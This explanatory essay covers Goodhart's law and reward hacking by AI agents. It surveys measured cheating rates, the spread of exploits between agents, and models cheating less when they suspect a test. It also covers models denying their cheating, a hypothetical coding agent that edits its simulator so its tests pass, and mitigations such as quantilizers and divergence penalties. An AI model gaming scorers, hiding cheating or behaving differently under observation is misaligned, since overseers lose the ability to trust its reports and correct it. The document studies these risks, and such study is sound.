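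METR also examined o3's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries and returned the 15 that looked most like cheating, plus ten chosen at random. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged texts contained reasoning about reward hacking. In Thaman's tests, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the research institute MIRI, reports that agents sometimes cheat even after mentioning in their reasoning that they were instructed not to.

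Agents can also learn an exploit from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

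The formula r·e(n) assumes independent candidates, but these agents were not independent. One agent's discovery could make a rare exploit common within a single pool, and drawing more candidates from that pool would mostly produce more copies of the exploit.

METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, and infers that it had learned to cheat during training on similar tasks. Reinforcement may therefore give a model a general habit of looking for loopholes, and the model may then find the particular loophole in a new task by reasoning.

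*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret to prevent gaming, as when a company doesn't tell employees which metrics it uses, but predicts that this would fail against a superintelligent adversary. Secrecy can make it harder for a system to work out how it is scored by reasoning. It helps much less when the system learns by reinforcement, because training rewards whatever scores well, even if no one has revealed the rules.

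### How often do AI agents cheat?

METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. In one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

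METR then varied the instructions for one task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who attempted its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

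These counts probably miss some cheating. METR checked runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but two more were found only by reading the transcripts and one only by inspecting the scores. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its counts reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

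Audits of the same kind of task can therefore disagree widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts and had all 1,518 transcripts audited. With the ordinary prompt, models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the challenge without cheating in only 26.1%, so about 15% of these runs passed by cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier NIST audit, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

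The broadest current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the results:

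| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

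Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. It counts tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using. METR looked for a narrower set of behaviors, so its rates and Gray Swan's aren't directly comparable.

### What the differences between models imply

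Optimizing a model hard does not always make it cheat. If it did, the most capable models should be among the worst cheaters, but in Gray Swan's tests they were among those that cheated least. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both highly capable, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than its predecessor, Opus 5.

We can't tell from the table what caused the difference, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Other experiments changed one thing at a time. When Thaman closed simple loopholes in the tasks, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and success on the tasks did not fall. Those figures imply that the exploit rate went from about 6.5% to 0.8%. In the opening calculation, reducing the spread of gaming from 3 to 0.3 would raise the correlation between score and quality from 0.32 to 0.96.

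Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. Kouremetis found that prompts forbidding cheating reduced it from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%, a much bigger effect than METR had seen with o3. But eight of the 22 models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test, so a rule against one exploit can lead a model to use another.

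### Does a low rate in tests carry over to ordinary use?

A measured cheating rate is itself a proxy, and a model that recognizes a test can respond to that proxy too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, contains evidence of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. A judge concluded that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the card gives little detail about how the choices changed, so the 43% could include harmless adjustments as well as better behaviour put on for the test.

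This is directly relevant to the 4.1% rate for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 and its predecessor an artificial task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it tentative. Still, it shows that a model's cheating rate can depend heavily on whether the model has reason to think someone is measuring it.

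If those two rates held generally, and the model recognized 90% of tests but mistook 10% of ordinary tasks for tests, it would cheat in about 10% of tests and 31% of ordinary tasks. Nobody has measured these recognition rates for ordinary use, and the real gap could be much smaller. Gray Swan's results are good evidence of how the models behave in its scenarios, but weaker evidence of how they behave when they have no reason to suspect a test.

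Training against detected cheating can reduce the measured rate of cheating by a larger proportion than the actual rate, even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats obviously in 10% of runs and subtly in 1%, and a monitor catches 95% of obvious cheats and 20% of subtle ones. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often the monitor catches it, obvious cheating falls to 0.5% and subtle cheating to 0.8%. The monitor then flags about one fifteenth as many runs, but actual cheating falls only to about one eighth of its original rate, and most of what remains is subtle. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing detected cheating could also teach models to evade the monitor, and suggested fixing the exploited scoring function instead.

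In 2025 METR could take some comfort from how openly o3 described its cheating. By July 2026, that openness was less common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 explained some solutions so convincingly that the grader's accusations at first looked like errors, but its explanation didn't match the numbers in its own code.

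Observing ordinary use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the available records are poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are unlikely to report cheating they haven't noticed. The collection doesn't count the tasks that agents completed honestly, so it can't provide a rate to compare with Gray Swan's.

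## Can a strong optimizer be held close to what already exists?

A correlation between score and true value describes the outputs it was measured on. Developers can keep relying on it if they stop the optimizer from moving far from those outputs. Some methods limit how much more common the optimizer can make any output, while others lower the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar.

### Quantilizers

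MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of the work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

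Suppose an action has probability p under the base. The quantilizer gives it probability p/q if it lies in the top fraction and zero if it doesn't, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable. Now take any cost that is never negative, including one nobody has thought of. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, and therefore:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base

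If an action drawn from the base has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, an action drawn from a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one in ten thousand chance. This bound doesn't depend on how actions are scored, so it holds even if the disastrous ones score highest.

Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as probable, a cost that fell only on that action would violate the guarantee. Each action's probability can therefore be at most p/q, and the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get that maximum. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes this theorem as more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem applies when we know a safe way to act but know nothing about the costs except that they aren't negative.

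Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because it makes any output at most n times as common. Under the normal model, the best of 100 samples scores 2.51 on average, and a 1% quantilizer, which has the same bound, scores 2.67. The two methods differ much more when there is enough computing time to draw many samples. In the earlier example, one output in 10,000 got the top score regardless of its quality, and best-of-n almost always returned a flawed output at 100,000 samples. A quantilizer that draws 100,000 samples and picks at random from the top 1,000 returns a flawed output only about 1% of the time, and its average quality is about 2.6, compared with 0 for best-of-n.

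*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed reward is too high in some faulty states. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold and stays there. If 1,000 states pass and one of them is faulty, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in the faulty one. A maximizer would always end up there if that state had the highest observed reward.

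### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound only multiplies the base's own risk of disaster by 1/q. If one base action in 50 is disastrous and q = 1%, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base to a large heap of apples. Choosing an apple at random is very likely safe if only one is rotten, but someone has to know that only one is. To establish by testing, with 95% confidence, that disasters are rarer than one in a million, developers would have to check about three million base outputs and find no disasters.

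MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Suppose the hidden harms and benefits of base actions each average 5 units, so they cancel out. A 1% quantilizer could raise the harms to 500 and lose all the benefits, because the guarantee doesn't protect benefits.

Quantilizing also offers weaker protection when it is applied to many choices in a row. If a language model wrote a 20-word sentence by quantilizing each word with q = 10%, a particular sentence could become 10²⁰ times as probable, whereas quantilizing whole sentences with the same q limits the increase to ten times. If the choices are independent and their harms simply add up, the expected total harm is still at most ten times the base distribution's, so the danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of choices.

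The limits on how much risk can increase also multiply if each round's output becomes the base for the next. The Illinois maize breeders kept about one ear in five each year, so drawing one of the kept ears at random amounts to quantilizing that year's harvest with q = 20%. This allows risk to increase at most fivefold in one year, but by a factor of 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, over a hundred years. Breeding also creates ears that the first field never contained. With q = 1% and a base risk of one in a million, the limit on risk reaches 100% after three rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

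By design, a quantilizer cannot reliably produce results that are extremely rare in its base distribution. In an earlier example, a model solved a ten-step problem once in ten billion attempts before training and 35% of the time afterwards. A 1% quantilizer of the untrained model would solve it at most once in 100 million attempts. Solving it reliably would require a q of about one in ten billion, which would leave no useful bound on the probability of a disaster that the base causes once in a million attempts.

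GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers of language models usually rely on penalties instead.

### Penalties for moving away from the base model

The usual training objective, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is:

average score − τ·KL

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that a catastrophic failure can occur even when the divergence is small, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

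If true reward has a limited range, limiting KL divergence provides some protection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies to true reward the same square-root bound that Wahi applied to the score's errors. For rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in either direction to 0.1. At 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 19 samples, the limit is 1, the reward's full range, so the bound no longer provides any protection.

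The chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Both are averages over the new outputs, but KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and then subtracts 1. In an earlier example, where a model raised the share of enormously overrated outputs from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

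Limiting chi-squared also limits the score's error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on the base model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error on the new outputs ≤ ε·√(1 + χ²)

If ε is 0.05 and χ² is 3, the average error is at most 0.1. With the same ε, a 1% quantilizer has a χ² of 99, so its average error is at most 0.5. Developers can estimate ε from ordinary outputs, although a modest sample might miss rare, large errors.

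Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base a selection method on this inequality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* The method samples N outputs and picks one at random according to weights. The weight is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly with the score above it. With a KL penalty, the weights rise exponentially instead. If the scores range from 0 to ten times the penalty's strength, the chi-squared weights can make an output at most 11 times as common, and the KL weights up to about 22,000 times.

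Huang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, drawing more samples can't push their method's expected true reward below a certain floor. Best-of-n has no such guarantee. Their method also benefits more from a better reward model. If the reward model's error ε falls to a thousandth of its value, the worst-case shortfall falls to roughly a thousandth with a well-chosen penalty, but only to roughly a hundredth with best-of-n, even at the ideal number of samples.

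They tested both methods on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using up to 8,192 samples per problem. These are the percentage changes in accuracy from the base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
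| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The chi-squared method helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Across three sets of problems, it had a higher average than best-of-n in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparisons also favoured the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues used the best penalty strength they found but didn't tune the number of samples for best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues likewise found that softening best-of-n helps most when the reward model is poor.

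### What a correlation of 0.8 guarantees

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee from the correlation itself. Measure changes in score and true value in standard deviations of the base distribution. If the two have correlation r under the base, then:

change in true value ≥ [change in score − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

This holds whatever the shape of the errors, as long as the optimizer uses only outputs that the base can produce. For best-of-n without ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the formula gives these guarantees:

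| Samples | True value under the normal model | Guaranteed by the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 2.01 | −2.13 |

The guarantee is greatest at about five samples. Beyond 21 samples it is negative, so the correlation alone no longer rules out doing worse than picking at random. The normal model's steady improvement after that depends on its other assumptions.

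Laidlaw and colleagues also studied agents that act repeatedly, for which limiting each action may not be enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A controller could give slightly less insulin at each step and stay close to the base controller's actions, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalized differences in how often the two controllers reached each combination of situation and action. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where values closer to zero are better:

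| Simulation | Base controller | Score with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulation, the score was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Both penalties prevented this kind of collapse. In the glucose simulation, extending the penalty to situations mattered more than the choice of divergence, since a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9. In chatbot training, where each answer counts as a single action, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller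 than the variation between runs.

The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the best-performing penalty strength, which a developer would have to measure true reward to find.

### Softened and tuned best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If the scores span a range R, selection makes no output more than e^(λR) times as common as it was, however large n is. With λR = 4.6, that limit is about 100, the same as for a 1% quantilizer.

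*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and returns the best of that many samples. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. Developers can therefore closely imitate training with different KL penalties by changing the Poisson distribution's mean, without retraining the model.

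They also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, which uses both proxy and true scores to find the setting where true value peaks. It relies on a theorem that true value has at most one turning point as the number of samples rises. The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if their proxy scores rank between the top 10% and the top 1%, or in the top 0.001%, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of best-of-n is then 0.09 with one sample, 0.71 with 25, 0.01 with 1,000 and nearly 1 with a million. There is at most one peak if true value rises with proxy rank and then falls, which may be the usual case.

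Tuning can correct only for faults that appear among the outputs with known true scores. If a rare flaw is missing from those outputs, the estimated curve will show no decline.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

A chi-squared penalty also discourages outputs that are unusual because they are unusually good. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its prediction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward before picking the answer with the highest score.

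They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model, training the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in percent with 512 samples, followed in brackets by the highest accuracy at any number of samples up to 512:

| Problems | Reward only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
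| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, the combined method beat the reward model alone even when the reward model used its best number of samples, so the combined method did more than stop the search early. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best, even though the small network that judged familiarity had seen only GSM8K answers.

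Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one case, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer didn't follow the required format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the network predicted its representations poorly. Larger networks predicted representations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the representations of strange answers well.

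This method has a proof only for a simplified linear case, not a general guarantee like the quantilizer's. Yu and colleagues tested it for selecting outputs but not for training. A guided search could look for outputs that get a high reward and wrongly seem familiar, much as evolved images fooled three classifiers at once.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes an earlier method that applied pessimism to guided search for new designs. It trains a predictor on a fixed set of measured designs. During training, gradient ascent finds designs that the predictor scores highly, and a penalty lowers their scores to keep the predictor from overestimating designs just outside its data. But because nobody has measured the new designs yet, the penalty can also lower the score of one that really is better.

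### The price of staying close

In the cake example, a 1% quantilizer that picks from ordinary recipes averages about 2.3 in enjoyment. The hill-climber reached 5.0 after three rounds but fell to −36.8 after twelve. Staying close to ordinary recipes prevents the later collapse but also rules out the best cake. Similarly, a 1% quantilizer applied to the maize field of 1896 would have picked ears with about 5.8% oil, while a century of breeding reached 22.4%.

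Huang and colleagues prove that every method that relies on an imperfect score faces a version of this trade-off. For any such method, there are cases in which it falls short of some better way of answering by at least a quarter of ε·√C, however much computing time it uses. Here C is the average, over the better way's outputs, of how many times more probable it makes them than the base does. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125, and this minimum doubles each time C quadruples.

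The shortfall can shrink if the score becomes more accurate or the base produces good outputs more often. Measuring the true value of new outputs can help with both, as when the enzyme designers tested each round of designs before making the next. An optimizer kept close to tested outputs can then move further from its starting point, but only as fast as people can test its new outputs.

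## Does the statistical picture make the danger look too small or too large?

In the normal model, choosing by an imperfect score does better on average than choosing at random, and better still with more candidates. Some writers on AI risk think this picture is far too mild to describe a powerful optimizer. Others think the fear of imperfect scores is exaggerated, because modern systems learn what people want from huge numbers of examples and may come close enough.

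### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for more alarm in the essay *Goodhart's Curse*. A powerful agent that optimizes a proxy U for the true value V will in effect seek out the places where U is too high, even if the agent isn't hostile. This happens because it looks for very large values of U, which are unusually likely to be overestimates of V.

The essay's example has ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and our estimates of their value have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the errors have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is right on average. But the highest estimate among the good actions will be about 12, and each bad action has a 37% chance of an estimate above that. If we choose the action with the highest estimate, we will pick a bad one about 90% of the time and get −17 on average, compared with −5 for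 picking at random. With fifty actions of each kind, a bad pick is practically certain.

A standard Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate according to how noisy it is. Suppose we expect actions to be worth about 0, give or take 20. An estimate of 96 with an error of 100 then shrinks to 3.7, while an estimate of 12 with an error of 2 hardly changes, so we pick a good action. Yudkowsky objects that this requires knowing the errors. If we thought the noisy estimates had an error of only 10, the 96 would shrink to 77 and we would pick the bad action again. A search over a wide enough space will tend to find the places where we have made that mistake.

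He makes the same objection to having the AI treat its objective as uncertain and learn more about it. Suppose its designers precisely define human values as whatever human brains want. A young AI knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people tell it to stop. A later version scans a brain, works out exactly what the definition implies, and concludes that it should give everyone heroin. It learns nothing more from people shouting "stop", because it already knows what the definition requires. The uncertainty protected people only until the AI worked out what the flawed definition implied.

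The argument describes a real mechanism but doesn't establish how often that mechanism determines the outcome. The ten-action example depends on the worst actions also having the noisiest estimates. If all ten errors had a standard deviation of 2, we would essentially never pick a bad action. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and that with two correlated normal variables, picking the highest score remains the best strategy.

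Yudkowsky hints at those conditions with the example of an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness and fills the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. Maximizing happiness would have produced more smiles than usual, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the possible number, whereas maximizing smiles produces a world that scores terribly on happiness. This asymmetry can't happen in the normal model, because the correlation is the same in both directions.

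Yudkowsky also warns that the search might find a loophole in any definition of mild optimization. This is less of a problem for a quantilizer because its bound holds whatever the score is, but someone still has to know how safe its base distribution is.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give exact conditions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent chooses a policy (a complete way of behaving), and the environment turns it into an outcome. The true reward depends only on the outcome. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

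To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward. An uninformed policy contains no information about either the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. An uninformed reward is a goal unrelated to what the designer wants, pursued by an agent that understands the world very well. If a superintelligent robot maximized the output of a random network that scores camera images, it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the second case is much worse than the first because the agent is competent, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

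In one example, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Anyone who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many such failures to list in advance.

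Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a safe one.

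A simplified case shows why the two are combined in this way. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable, so each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, and an uninformed policy is safe 99% of the time, matching that policy takes about 9.8 bits per group. The proxy therefore needs about 9.8 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. A person who compares two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take around ten billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest proxy training set had 300,000.

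That is a lot of human judgment, but a language model's training text takes up many terabytes, and some of it is about what people want. In the theorem, such text counts as part of what the designer communicates. So a requirement of this size doesn't by itself make a safe objective impossible.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to provide for millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem depends on how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one fully. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough, however long the full description would be. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

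### Which assumptions matter most?

The first version of the theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the rewards of all the others. An agent that learned one blackout was bad could then infer nothing about a second blackout a minute later. People's preferences are nothing like this, and a reward model works only because similar outcomes tend to have similar value.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters with the same reward throughout each cluster. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a cluster contains a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance that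 any of them is attainable is still one in a billion. If each is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the requirement falls from billions of bits to fewer than twenty. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, a failed transformer rules out some ways of keeping the lights on but leaves others.

Near-perfect optimization is another strong assumption. The agent in the theorem finds the best policy for its proxy, but developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when it would to future work.

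The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it does not cover an agent that keeps asking people about unfamiliar outcomes or receives corrections as it works. Marklund and colleagues consider such feedback a promising way to reduce the risk. Like the poultry breeders' decision to add leg health to their index, it works only if people notice a problem while they can still correct it. The theorem covers only objectives that judge outcomes, not those that judge actions directly, as when a model learns to imitate people.

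Another of their theorems is more encouraging. They add a KL penalty to the agent's proxy objective for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can communicate, some combination of proxy and penalty strength then gives a better result than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too little capability achieves nothing and too much is catastrophic.

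We can see why it holds from the form of the penalty. The best policy mix under a KL penalty multiplies each starting policy's probability by an exponential function of λ times its expected proxy reward, where λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is small, the change in true reward is approximately

λ × (covariance of proxy and true reward among the starting policies)

If the proxy and the true goal are positively correlated at the starting point, a capable agent's first small step is an improvement. The ordinary correlation used in the statistics of selection therefore gives a guarantee about such an agent, but only near its starting point. The theorem doesn't determine how large the improvement is or where to stop.

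### Faces and the size of an error

Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the danger may be much smaller than this. She points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values after reflecting in different ways. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. Alignment therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but nobody knows how close is close enough.

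Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's earlier claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving one ingredient out of a description of human values could ruin the result. Without boredom, for instance, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that one could call faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators that learn from photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits were obviously misshapen. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from a great deal of data makes smaller errors of a different kind.

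Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. If the score differs from the true value by at most ε in every possible situation, then maximizing the score loses at most 2ε of true value. In the worst case, the score overrates the chosen option by ε and underrates the best one by ε. With values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, an optimizer of any strength loses at most 0.02.

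But an error can also be small on average and very large in a few cases, as with the rare flawed outputs that best-of-n eventually returns. Jenner and Treutlein expect errors of this kind. Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. A score that reflects how things look to people would be right in nearly every ordinary case but badly wrong when the AI has tampered with the sensors.

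They similarly reply that a face generator shows AI can produce samples from a distribution it has learned, but not that AI can judge extreme candidates. If we searched for the picture that a classifier rates as most face-like, we would not expect to get a face, and the experiments with synthesized images support this. A generator that occasionally produces green goo spoils only those pictures, but if a face detector rates the goo highest, a strong search will return it every time.

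This reply weakens Grace's analogy but doesn't refute the larger point. The generator shows that a learned model can capture a complicated concept without dropping an essential part, which many people once doubted. If sampling is good enough for the job, nobody has to search for the highest score. Grace argues that buyers may prefer systems that don't pursue a goal by every available means, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

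I think the main disagreement is about tasks nobody has managed before. Jenner and Treutlein answer that people will also want AI to do these tasks, such as preventing all disease. There are no successes to imitate, so any system that does them must find a new method.

 Sampling is the safer method wherever good examples exist, and the case for danger is strongest where they don't.

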